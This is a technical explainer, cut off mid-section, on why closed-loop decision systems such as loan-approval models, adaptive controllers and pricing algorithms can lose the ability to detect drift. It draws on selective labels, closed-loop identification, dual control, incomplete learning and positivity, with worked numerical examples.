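# Closed-loop feedback and the loss of drift detection in deployed AI systems

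## Feedback, drift and what a detector needs to see

Banks, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who goes free before trial and who gets a medical test. Each model learns how inputs, such as the details on a loan application, relate to an outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. Once the model guides decisions, those decisions also determine which outcomes can be recorded. This creates a closed loop, in which the system's decisions affect the data later used to train or check it.

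Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how outcomes depend on them. A drift detector is a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when incoming data or errors no longer match a reference. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the literature on these detectors at more than five hundred papers. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of this literature assumes the deployed model does not contribute to the drift. In a closed loop the model may well contribute to it, and the model's decisions may also prevent the observations that would reveal a change.

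### A lender with good charts

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender accepts everyone below 10%. The model assigns a 15% probability to each of 3,000 applicants, for example those with short employment histories, so the lender refuses them all. The other 7,000 get loans and default at the predicted rate of 4%.

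Now the group's true default rate falls to 5%. Of its 3,000 members, 2,850 would repay, and the lender ought to want them as customers. But it has made them no loans, so it has no repayment data on them. Its charts still show 7,000 borrowers defaulting at the predicted 4%. If it retrains the model every month, it adds 7,000 new outcomes to the training data, but none from the group the model is wrong about.

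Real lenders have gaps of this kind, often wider ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 public files of the American online lender LendingClub, which contain 390,644 applications but only 53,367 loans. None of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 got a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-analyses the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted, but there is no way to know how many of the 5,780 applicants the bank did not accept would have defaulted.

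The charts can also make a lender's model look better than it is, even when nothing has changed. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a test set of accepted applicants overstates how well the model would do on everyone who applies, because it leaves out the people an earlier model judged riskiest.

### What drifts, and why

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The probability of seeing a given pair splits into two factors:

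P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes who applies, and P(Y|X) describes how likely applicants with given details are to default. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, uses this split to classify drift. If more students start applying but students repay as they always did, only P(X) has changed, which is called virtual drift or covariate shift. If the same sort of people apply but repay differently, P(Y|X) has changed, which is called real drift or concept drift. This second kind is the lender's problem. P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change together.

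Drift can also be classified by its cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues call drift performative when the deployed model's predictions or decisions cause it, and intrinsic when something else does. If a recovering job market makes the refused group safer, the drift is intrinsic. Performative drift occurs when the lender charges higher interest to borrowers with worse scores, which makes the instalments harder to meet and causes some people to default who would otherwise have paid. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) also use this example in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*.

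Performative drift can change either factor. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A triage model may change which patients turn up, and a model that triggers preventive care changes what happens to patients with given symptoms. An ageing population, by contrast, changes the mix of patients whatever model the hospital uses.

Gower-Winter and colleagues note that an ordinary detector does not distinguish between the causes of drift. An alarm means only that something changed, but the lender needs to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. Retraining on recent data is sensible if defaults rise because the economy has weakened. But if the lender's own rates are causing the defaults, retraining raises the predicted risk and therefore the rates, which leads to more defaults.

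### Watching inputs and watching errors

One broad family of drift detectors compares recent inputs with a reference sample to check whether, for example, the spread of incomes, ages or loan amounts has changed. The other compares predictions with outcomes and raises an alarm when the error rate rises. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), most detectors track a model's performance in this second way.

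Input detectors need no outcomes, so they can react within days, but they can't detect drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. Anything the lender computes from applications alone is a function of X, including the model's risk scores and any measure of their uncertainty. If P(X) stays the same, so do the distributions of all these quantities, and an alarm is no more likely after the drift than in an ordinary month. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits the general point to a 2010 paper by Žliobaitė. When Solozobov injected this kind of drift into fraud data, the input-based monitors missed it.

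In practice, the two factors often change together. A better job market would probably alter the employment histories on the application forms too, and an input detector might pick that up. The lender would then know that its applicants had changed, but not that the 3,000 had become good risks. Input changes can also be harmless, and a lender that treats each one as a fault will retrain unnecessarily.

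Error detectors measure something closer to what the lender cares about, but they need outcomes soon after each prediction. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, which assumes that each true outcome arrives before the next prediction. Loan outcomes take longer. Even in card fraud, where answers come fairly fast, the bank waits days or weeks for customers to report charges they did not make. Solozobov calls this wait a blind period and estimates that, with the checks regulated firms run before they change a model, the time from first suspicion to confirmation can exceed six months. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), this delay is much of the reason researchers turned to input detectors.

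Late outcomes eventually arrive, but a refused applicant never produces a repayment record. When outcomes are missing in this way, the usual practice is to compute the error only on the cases that have them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this the naive estimator and sets out to correct its selection bias. For the lender, it is the error rate on the 7,000.

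Even if every outcome were recorded promptly, error would be an imperfect measure of drift. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the connection between a model's loss and real drift as rather vague. If the lender had been lending to the group all along, the fall in the default rate from 15% to 5% would have cut the group's monthly defaults from 450 to 150. A detector built to catch rising errors would have missed this large change in P(Y|X).

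It is hard to say how well any of this works in live systems. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in production, and 45 did not formally evaluate it at all.

### How the loop removes the signal

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this selective labels, meaning that the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses another standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can find out whether that person would have come back for trial.

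The damage from selective labels depends on how the lender chooses applicants. If it decides only on the recorded inputs X, the relation it observes between X and the outcome Y among accepted applicants is the true one, but it can't observe that relation beyond the cutoff. If staff also use information that never enters the data, the observed relation is skewed even among accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who rejects an applicant over a court judgment that the model has no field for. The remaining applicants are safer than their recorded details suggest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that hidden labels can produce an apparent shift in P(Y|X), so selection can look like drift as well as hide it.

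Retraining on the accepted cases does not fix this and can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. Put in terms of lending, every applicant repays. Nine in ten have the feature value −1, and one in ten has the value +1. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and a maximum B, which sets how strongly it favours the +1 applicants. The best fit to everyone's outcomes is θ = 0, which treats all applicants alike. But if θ starts anywhere above 0, the lender accepts only the +1 applicants. Because they all repay, refitting on their outcomes moves θ straight to B. The lender now rejects nine tenths of a population that always repays, with the greatest confidence the model can express. The model is contrived, since no value of θ lets it predict that both groups repay. Still, the example shows that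 selection alone can cause this harm, because the population never reacts to the model.

**Actions that follow the model too rigidly.** A lender that sets interest rates strictly by risk score can record every outcome and still be unable to tell what caused it. Suppose the lender charges half a percentage point for each point of a risk score x, so that the rate is r = 0.5x. Suppose the default rate, in percentage points, is αx + βr, where α is the effect of the borrower's own riskiness and β is the effect of the interest rate. Substituting for r gives a default rate of (α + 0.5β)x, so the lender can estimate only the sum α + 0.5β from its records. If defaults rise by two percentage points for each point of score, α = 2 with β = 0 fits perfectly, and so does α = 0 with β = 4. In the first case interest rates have no effect on defaults, while in the second they cause the entire rise in defaults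 with score.

The file has no pair of similar borrowers on different rates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that when predictions are a fixed function of the inputs, data on inputs, predictions and outcomes cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the inputs without further assumptions. They also find ways around this, such as using a hard cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are similar but get different treatment, so their outcomes can be compared, although without stronger assumptions the comparison holds only near the cutoff. The cleanest remedy is to assign predictions at random, as a drug trial assigns treatments. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) do this in *Actions Have Consequences* and test whether the outcomes of the two groups differ.

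Outcomes or errors can change before anyone counts them. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate a self-defeating prediction with a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted. A nurse follows up, and the patient stays well. The prediction then looks wrong in the data, and a new model trained on those records would rate such patients as low-risk, even though they stayed well only because someone intervened. The error signal can disappear in a similar way when a model updates itself continuously. Minato and colleagues show that such a model may correct its mistakes before a separate monitor has gathered enough of them to raise an alarm.

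### Being wrong and being unable to find out

A weather service that forecasts a dry Tuesday will know by Wednesday if it was wrong, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. The lender's error about the 3,000 is larger and more expensive, and it could last for years, because it leads the lender to refuse the loans whose repayment would reveal it.

Performative prediction, the study of models that influence the data they predict, has a formal counterpart to this trap. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it induces gives the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, liken this stability to an echo chamber because the data a stable model induces do not refute it. Another model might do much better if the lender deployed it, but the lender cannot tell that from the data it has.

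The default rate among refused applicants is no longer identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. More data would fix a small sample, but not this problem. After ten years the lender holds 840,000 repayment records, which are equally consistent with a refused group that defaults at 15%, one whose default rate has fallen from 15% to 5%, and one that has always defaulted at 5%. The records can only set limits on the default rate among all applicants. Each month 280 accepted borrowers default, and accepting the refused applicants too would have added between 0 and 3,000 defaults. The overall rate is therefore between 2.8% and 32.8%, and another decade of the same records would not narrow that range.

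Lenders often fill the gap with assumptions. Reject inference, the usual method in credit scoring, estimates how refused applicants would have repaid from how accepted applicants behaved. Kozodoi and colleagues tested it on real loans and found only modest potential for improving scoring models. *The price of a weak shadow variable* goes further and argues that the German bank's data do not identify what the method is meant to correct. Even if an assumption about refused applicants is true, it can stop being true without any change in the lender's records, which is a problem for drift detection.

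The alternative is deliberate exploration, which means taking some actions that the current model rates as inferior in order to learn from the results. The lender could approve a few of the 3,000 at random each month and see whether they repay. About one in seven would default at the old rate and about one in twenty at the new one, so with enough loans the lender could tell the two rates apart. The number of loans needed depends on how small a change the lender wants to detect. Few researchers have had such data. Kozodoi and colleagues, who obtained a sample of randomly approved loans from a lender, could name only one earlier group of studies with anything similar. Data on randomly assigned interest rates are rarer still. In 2022 Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote that the rules on lending institutions prevented them from observing such a case.

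## Proofs from control theory

Control engineers studied closed loops long before lenders used machine learning. A controller measures an output, such as the temperature of a furnace, and adjusts an input, such as the fuel supply, to hold the output near a target. To improve the controller, engineers need to know how the input affects the output. They often have to find out while the controller is running, because switching it off would be unsafe or stop production. They call this closed-loop identification, and its theory gives exact conditions under which they can learn how the system behaves from the records of a running controller.

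### Different systems, identical records

Let y(t) be the distance of the output from its target at time t, and u(t) the input. In a simple case,

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step, and b is the effect of one unit of input. The controller follows a fixed rule, u(t) = −k·y(t), which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

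y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise

so the records depend on a and b only through a − bk. With k = 0.8, a system with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A system with a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the system drifts from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.25), all the observations keep the same distribution, and a drift detector is no more likely to raise an alarm than before. Yet the input has lost half its power. The value of k that would bring the next output to zero on average is a/b, which has gone from 1.8 to 2.8.

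Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, show how wide this ambiguity is. Adding any number to b, and k times that number to a, leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Even (a, b) = (0.5, 0) fits, which would mean that the input has no effect. Knowing a resolves the ambiguity, because b then follows from the value of a − bk, but knowing only k does not.

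Drift is completely invisible only if it keeps a − bk constant. If b alone fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a − bk would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and deviations would last longer, which a detector could pick up. But a rise in a alone from 0.9 to 1.1 would have the same effect on the records. In this kind of loop, engineers will often be able to see that something has changed but not what.

This ambiguity has misled engineers in practice. *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a continuous metal-casting machine whose controller moves a valve to keep the molten metal in the mould at a steady height. The company fitted models to records from normal operation, but the controllers it designed from those models worked very badly. The models mostly described the existing controller in reverse. In the example above, u = −0.8y also means y = −1.25u,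 a relation that holds perfectly in the records but contains no information about a or b. Engineers later added a test signal at a few frequencies and, using only the response at those frequencies, got a model very close to the one theory predicted.

Economists have a similar puzzle called Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who compared a central bank that keeps prices steady to a thermostat. A good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days and holds the room at 20 degrees. Someone who has only the records will see fuel use vary while the temperature stays constant, and may conclude that the furnace has no effect on the room. If the furnace failed completely, the room would soon get cold. If it gradually lost efficiency, the thermostat would burn more fuel to hold the same temperature, and the owner might attribute the higher fuel bill to a cold winter.

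### What restores identifiability

Gustavsson and colleagues prove that engineers can recover a and b by adding a test signal, moving the target or alternating between rules. Suppose they add a signal v(t), chosen independently of the noise, so that u(t) = −0.8y(t) + v(t). The output then follows

y(t+1) = (a − 0.8b)·y(t) + b·v(t) + noise

and its response to v reveals b, which is 0.5 before the drift and 0.25 after it. Moving the target has the same effect, because the target enters the rule just as v does.

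Alternating between k = 0.8 and k = 0.4 can distinguish the two systems without an added signal. The system (0.9, 0.5) gives a − bk = 0.5 under k = 0.8 and 0.7 under k = 0.4, while (0.7, 0.25) gives 0.5 and 0.6. The two rules provide two equations for the two unknowns, a and b. This works only if a and b stay the same while the rules alternate. If the system drifts when the rule changes, the two equations describe different systems. An independent test signal avoids this problem because b can be estimated without changing the rule.

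The test signal or target must keep varying enough, a condition called persistent excitation. To check it, engineers put the last m values of the signal in a vector, multiply the vector by its own transpose and average the result over time. The signal is persistently exciting of order m if this average is positive definite, which means roughly that no weighted sum of the m values stays at zero. A constant signal fails for m = 2 because each value minus the previous one is always zero, so their effects cannot be separated. Independent random values pass for every m. The original loop fails for a similar reason, because under u = −0.8y the sum u + 0.8y is always zero, so the data cannot separate a from b.

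Some fixed rules create enough variation without outside help. Suppose the controller responds to the previous output instead of the current one, so that u(t) = −0.8y(t−1). Then

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − 0.8b·y(t−1) + noise

and the records determine both a and b. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, worked out exactly when a fixed rule is enough for a system with one input and one output. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, extended such results to systems with several of each.

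This works only if the engineer knows that y(t−1) has no effect of its own. If it has an effect of size c, the engineer can determine only c − 0.8b from the records. An engineer who leaves c out of the model will get a precise but wrong estimate of b. Gustavsson and colleagues show that this sort of mistake cannot be detected from the same records, so the engineer needs to know the form of the system beforehand.

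Test signals also push the output away from its target. Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, consider this a particular drawback when engineers continuously monitor a loop for faults, and ask whether switching between rules is enough without test signals. They prove that, under mild conditions, switching among almost any set of 2M + 1 rules makes it possible to distinguish all the possible systems, where M is the number of dimensions in which the unknown parameters can vary. That would be five rules for a and b, although two are enough in the simple example. Some of these sets also keep the system stable in normal conditions, if at least one suitable stabilising rule exists.

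When engineers do use a test signal, they can leave the feedback on. For a first-order system like the one above, with a limit on the output's variance, Gustavsson and colleagues find that the best experiment is to control the output as tightly as possible and then add a random test signal until the variance reaches the limit. If b = 0.5, the noise variance is 1 and the output variance may rise by 10%, the test signal can have a variance of 0.4. However, controlling the output this tightly requires already knowing a and b.

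### Caution and probing

In all these schemes an engineer decides when to experiment. In 1960–61 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed building that decision into the controller. In dual control, as Feldbaum called it, the controller chooses each input both for its immediate effect and for what it will reveal about the system. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with two simpler approaches, using an example that reduces to

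y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Only b is unknown. The controller has an estimate b̂ with variance p, and the noise has variance 1. The aim is to keep the squared output small.

Certainty equivalence means acting as if the estimate were exactly true, which gives u = −y/b̂. A cautious controller takes the uncertainty into account. The expected square of the next output is

(y + b̂u)² + p·u² + 1

where p·u² is the extra risk of using an input whose effect is uncertain. The input that minimises this sum is

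u = −b̂y/(b̂² + p)

When the controller measures the next output, the variance of its estimate falls from p to p/(1 + p·u²), so a larger input u makes the estimate more precise. The table shows the trade-off for b̂ = 1, y = 1 and p = 9. Its last column assumes that b drifts, adding 1 to the variance at each step.

| Input u | Expected square of next output | Variance of b̂ after the step | Variance if b also drifts |
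|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| −0.1 (cautious) | 1.90 | 8.26 | 9.26 |
| −0.5 | 3.50 | 2.77 | 3.77 |
| −1 (certainty equivalence) | 10.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

Certainty equivalence does five times worse on the next step than doing nothing. The cautious input does best on that step but provides very little information about b. If b is constant, p falls slightly, to 8.26, but if b drifts, p rises to 9.26, which makes the next cautious input smaller for the same output and estimate. The controller gradually shuts itself down, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. The term appears in the title of Wittenmark's 1971 report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

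The shutdown need not be permanent. When p is large, a cautious input reduces p by about b̂²y² per step, so p shrinks only if b̂²y² is greater than the variance added by drift. In this example the output wanders when the controller does little, and it may eventually move far enough from the target to make the controller act again. But if b̂ is exactly 0, the input is 0 whatever the output, and the estimate can never improve. Drift detection matters most for systems that vary over time. Ritschel (2025), in the lecture notes *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, concludes that cautious control suits systems whose parameters are nearly constant but is unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

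Certainty equivalence learns quickly in the table only because it happens to choose a large input. If the objective penalizes inputs at all and b̂ is 0, it also chooses an input of 0, and the records will never provide evidence against the estimate. The lender that refuses the 3,000 applicants is in much the same position.

Certainty equivalence can also work well without correct estimates. Suppose a and b are both unknown and the controller aims to bring the next output to zero, so it sets k to the ratio of its estimates, â/b̂. If those estimates were right, successive outputs would be uncorrelated. The records will match this prediction only if a − bk = 0, which means that k equals the true ratio a/b, and this can hold even if â and b̂ are both wrong. Drift that made this rule wrong would make successive outputs correlated, so the records can show that the rule needs changing even when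 they cannot be used to identify a and b.

Whether probing is worthwhile depends on how long the controller can use what it learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an input into three parts: the cost if the estimates were exact, a caution term for uncertainty the input cannot reduce, and a probing term for uncertainty it can reduce. They tested several controllers on seven versions of a two-step problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each.

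In one version, the initial estimate of b was 0, so the input was equally likely to push the output up or down. Certainty equivalence, the cautious rule and two other methods designed to learn all set the first input to 0, and their average cost was 24.10. A controller with the probing term set it to 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70. The best possible first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. But in the other six versions, the cautious rule had a lower average cost than the probing controller. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious rule's good results mainly to the short horizon, but also to the information about b that ordinary inputs already provided.

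### Quiet spells and bursts

An adaptive controller keeps updating its estimates while it runs. To follow drift, it usually gives old data less and less weight. This becomes dangerous when the signals in the loop barely change, because the new data may not contain enough information to replace what is being lost.

When the earlier system (0.9, 0.5) runs under k = 0.8, the new data fit any pair of estimates with â − 0.8b̂ = 0.5. As the older data fade, noise can move the estimates far along that line, for example to (0.58, 0.1). If the controller then recalculates its rule to bring the next output to zero, it sets k = 0.58/0.1 = 5.8. In the real system, a − bk is then 0.9 − 2.9 = −2, so each deviation doubles and changes sign at every step. A deviation of 0.1 becomes −0.2, then 0.4, then −0.8.

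These swings, under a new value of k, supply the missing variation. The estimates recover, the controller steadies the output, and the cycle can start again. Engineers call this bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, analyses a simplified random model and finds a long-run distribution with a tall peak and fat tails, meaning that values are usually close to the centre but occasionally extreme. Engineers can prevent bursts by not updating the estimates when the data carry too little information. But frozen estimates cannot follow drift, so the controller may still be wrong when it next has to act. A small, continuous test signal avoids the choice between bursts and frozen estimates, but it always reduces accuracy somewhat.

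### Why exact dual control is rare

An exact dual controller would consider everything it might learn from each possible input before choosing one. The natural method is to work backwards from the last step, where the cautious rule is optimal because no later step can use new knowledge. One step earlier, the controller has to average over all the estimates and variances it might have by the last step, which depend on the input it chooses now. Klenske and Hennig show that this average has no closed formula even with one unknown parameter and two steps. They approximate it by sampling, and in their example the best first input is not zero but a value on either side of it.

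The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. If uncertainty about ten parameters is normally distributed, describing it takes ten means and 55 variances and covariances. A table with ten possible values for each of these 65 numbers would have 10⁶⁵ entries, before including the state of the system. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) therefore calls the optimal solution computationally intractable and notes that many practical methods start with a cautious controller and add some probing. Ritschel lists several ways to add probing, such as setting a minimum input size, rewarding the controller for reducing uncertainty or adding a random signal.

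Such approximations can now be very fast. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments*, built one that searches for a vehicle's most efficient cruising speed when road conditions are unknown. It needed at most 83 microseconds per decision on a typical vehicle processor. It saves time by planning only one step ahead and representing uncertainty with a small set of estimates.

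Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, gives an explicit solution for a broader class of systems than before, by planning for the worst case instead of averaging over probabilities. The system is

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where x is a list of measurements and w is a disturbance. A is known, there is a single input, and B can be anything within certain bounds. The controller has to cope with the worst B and the worst disturbances. Rantzer proves that the expected total cost of deviations and inputs stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance, provided that the multiple is large enough. An earlier solution allowed uncertainty only about the sign of B. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, had also treated finite lists of possible systems, for which a controller can keep one running score per candidate.

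Rantzer's controller needs only a fixed-size running sum of products of past measurements and inputs. When this sum clearly favours an estimate of B over its negative, the controller uses certainty equivalence. Otherwise it chooses the input at random. With no data, for example, it could choose between the normal input and its opposite with equal probability. A cautious controller would shrink the input at this point, but Rantzer's keeps the usual size and randomises the direction, so uncertainty can't turn it off. The proof assumes that A and B never change, and the running sum never discounts old data, so the proof does not guarantee that exploration will restart after drift.

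### From controllers to learned models

Most of these proofs assume that engineers know the form of the equations and lack only a few numbers. Machine-learning models often have millions of parameters and only approximate the system they describe, but the impossibility results still apply to them. If two systems produce records with the same distribution, a neural network trained on those records can't distinguish them, and a more flexible model only adds more explanations that fit the records. For example, a bigger model would not help the lender whose interest rates follow its risk scores exactly.

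The remedies carry over less well. For a model with a million freely varying parameters, Battistelli and Tesi's general formula would require 2,000,001 different rules. Fewer might be enough in a particular case, but the theorem does not give the number. Bazanella and colleagues define informative data without assuming that the true system is among the models considered, but they need that assumption to prove that the estimates converge to the truth. Cautious and dual controllers also rely on a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, and an error in the assumed form of the model can make p much too small. Kjellqvist and Rantzer's guarantees do allow for small departures from the assumed equations.

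Retraining may provide some useful variation by accident. A lender that updates its model every month changes its rule, much as an engineer switches between values of k. This helps only if the changes are large enough to affect decisions on similar applicants and the applicants' behaviour stays the same between updates. A lender that retrains because it suspects drift can't safely assume that behaviour has stayed the same.

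The biggest difference is selective labels. A controller normally receives a measurement of the output whatever input it chooses, but a lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The lender learns nothing about the 3,000 by switching between two lending rules if both refuse them. A test signal can fail in the same way. If the lender adds a random amount of up to two percentage points to each risk score, an applicant with a score of 15% is still above the 10% cutoff and gets no loan.

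## Proofs from pricing, statistics and machine learning

The lender gets no data from its refusals, but a system can fail to learn even when everything it does produces data. Economists call this incomplete learning, and in the 1970s and 1980s they showed that it can happen to a seller that doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller observes sales at every price it tries and can still settle permanently on the wrong one.

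### Uninformative prices

Suppose a shop's daily sales at price p follow either a steep demand curve, 10 − p, or a flat one, 7.5 − 0.5p, with the same random noise added to each. Revenue is price times sales:

steep: p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 when p = 5

flat: p(7.5 − 0.5p), which peaks at 28.125 when p = 7.5

At a price of 5, both curves give sales of 5. If the shop thinks demand is steep, it charges 5 and sells 5, as it expected. If demand is really flat, the shop loses 3.125 a day, or 11% of the best possible revenue, and sales at that price will never reveal the mistake. The same is true if demand was steep when the shop opened and became flat later. Sales stay at 5, so a drift detector can't detect the change.

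Whether the shop stays at 5 depends on how it handles doubt. Under certainty equivalence, it acts as if the likelier curve were true, so it stays at 5 once the steep curve seems likelier. A shop that maximises average revenue over both possibilities will charge a little more than 5 if it has any doubt. If it gives the flat curve a 10% probability, it charges 5.13. At that price, the steep curve predicts sales of 4.87 and the flat curve predicts 4.93, so the shop will eventually learn which curve is true, but very slowly.

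Averaging does not always help. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price to one customer at a time, as a lender does with a car loan. It calls a price uninformative if all the possible demand curves give the same chance of a sale at that price. In its main example, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p if demand is steep and 0.8 − 0.3p if it is flat. The best price is 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. A price of 1, which lies between them, is uninformative because half of customers buy in either case.

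A seller who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that demand is flat will calculate that 1 is the best price on average. Sales at that price cannot change the seller's belief, so the seller charges 1 forever. This loses about 8% of the maximum revenue if demand is steep and about 6% if it is flat.

The seller doesn't have to start with that exact belief. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, the seller's belief can approach two thirds but never cross it. Suppose the seller starts at one half. If demand is flat, the belief ought to rise to 1, but it always stops at two thirds. If demand is steep, the belief falls to 0, which is correct, or else gets stuck at two thirds with some probability P. Bayesian beliefs must on average stay where they started, so

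0.5 = 0.5 · (2/3) + 0.5 · P · (2/3)

which gives P = 0.5. From an even start, then, the seller ends up stuck three times out of four.

Some crossings are harmless because the best price jumps over the uninformative price. In another example from the same paper, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 when the seller's belief passes 0.54. The uninformative price, 0.95, falls in that gap, so the seller never charges it and learns quickly. A seller can also create such a gap by refusing to charge anything close to the uninformative price. The revenue lost by doing so stays bounded however long the seller trades.

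These sellers think only about the next sale, but planning ahead does not always prevent the problem. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller with a fixed list of prices may never find the best one, even when following the optimal long-run plan. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) found the same for a seller who can choose any price in a range. Both papers assume that the seller values future revenue less than present revenue, so what an experiment teaches may not be worth the money it costs today.

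Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extend the result to any finite number of possible demand curves, provided the seller gives the future a small enough weight. Near the trap the seller's prices are almost uninformative, so beliefs move in steps roughly proportional to their distance from it. A step that halves the distance, followed by one that increases it by half, leaves 75% of the original distance. Repeating such steps can make the belief converge to the trap. Loertscher and McLennan also suggest that exact traps are uncommon, because when each period has more than two possible outcomes, it would take a coincidence for one action to give each outcome the same probability under every hypothesis. But an action can become approximately uninformative after long use, they add, for example if the law has required it for years.

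Later work uses uninformative prices to show how hard learning can be. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023), which credits the idea to Broder and Rusmevichientong (2012), constructs a case in which the best price is uninformative, so the seller has to give up revenue to learn anything. *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (Javanmard, Nazerzadeh and Shao, 2020) constructs similar cases for marketplaces such as Airbnb, where customers choose among many products.

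Drift often fails to shake a seller out of the trap, as Keskin and Zeevi (2017) find in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*. They study certainty equivalence when customers' sensitivity to price is unknown, and prove that the estimate can settle on a wrong value. Large enough variations in price would rule this out, but equally large fluctuations in the true sensitivity do not. This is probably because the seller knows when it changed its price and can relate sales to that change, but cannot see when customers changed. Drift helps only if it carries the true value away from the trap faster than a critical rate. Keskin and Zeevi's remedy is to estimate from an adaptive window of recent data. Because the estimate then rests on less data, it keeps moving, and so does the price.

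### Beliefs about what never happens

If we treat the customers as the other player, the shop is in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. As Loertscher and McLennan note, players may still be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, does not allow such mistakes. The shop that charges 5 correctly predicts its sales at that price, but at 7.5 it expects to sell 2.5 and would sell 3.75.

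*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the lender's refusals, in online advertising. A retailer bids for adverts and learns from the clicks they bring. Certainty equivalence works well as long as changes in stock and time keep switching the bid on and off, because the clicks keep coming. When the retailer follows a plan that stops bidding, it gets no clicks and stops learning about them. A shop at an uninformative price has to change its price to learn, whereas the retailer can learn from any positive bid, as the lender can by making a loan.

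### A chance of every action

Statisticians state the lender's problem as follows. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would default on a loan and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the lender makes the loan. The lender records Y only when A = 1. Let e(x) be the probability that an applicant with details x gets a loan. If e(x) is above zero for every x, the lender can count each borrower 1/e(x) times, because

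average of A·Y/e(X) = average of Y over all applicants

Among applicants with details x, a share e(x) get loans, so each borrower is counted as 1/e(x) applicants. This weighting requires that, among applicants with the same details, who gets a loan is unrelated to who would repay. Choosing borrowers by lottery guarantees this, but the condition can fail when a loan officer uses private information.

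The requirement that e(x) be above zero is called positivity, or overlap. The lender's current rule violates it because e(x) is 0 for the 3,000 applicants it rejects. If the lender approved 2% of the 3,000 by lottery, it would make 60 loans a month, each representing 50 applicants. Three defaults among the 60 would give an estimate of 150 defaults among the 3,000, or 5%.

Positivity guarantees only that unlimited data would give the right answer. A lottery with one winner a month satisfies it, but the lender would need five years to make 60 loans. Comparing actions also requires that every kind of case have some chance of receiving each one. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a treatment works needs both treated and untreated patients of every kind.

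For drift detection, positivity must also hold over time. A lottery held last year shows how the refused group would have repaid then. If the lender stops holding lotteries, it can no longer detect changes in that group.

### Stable models and optimal models

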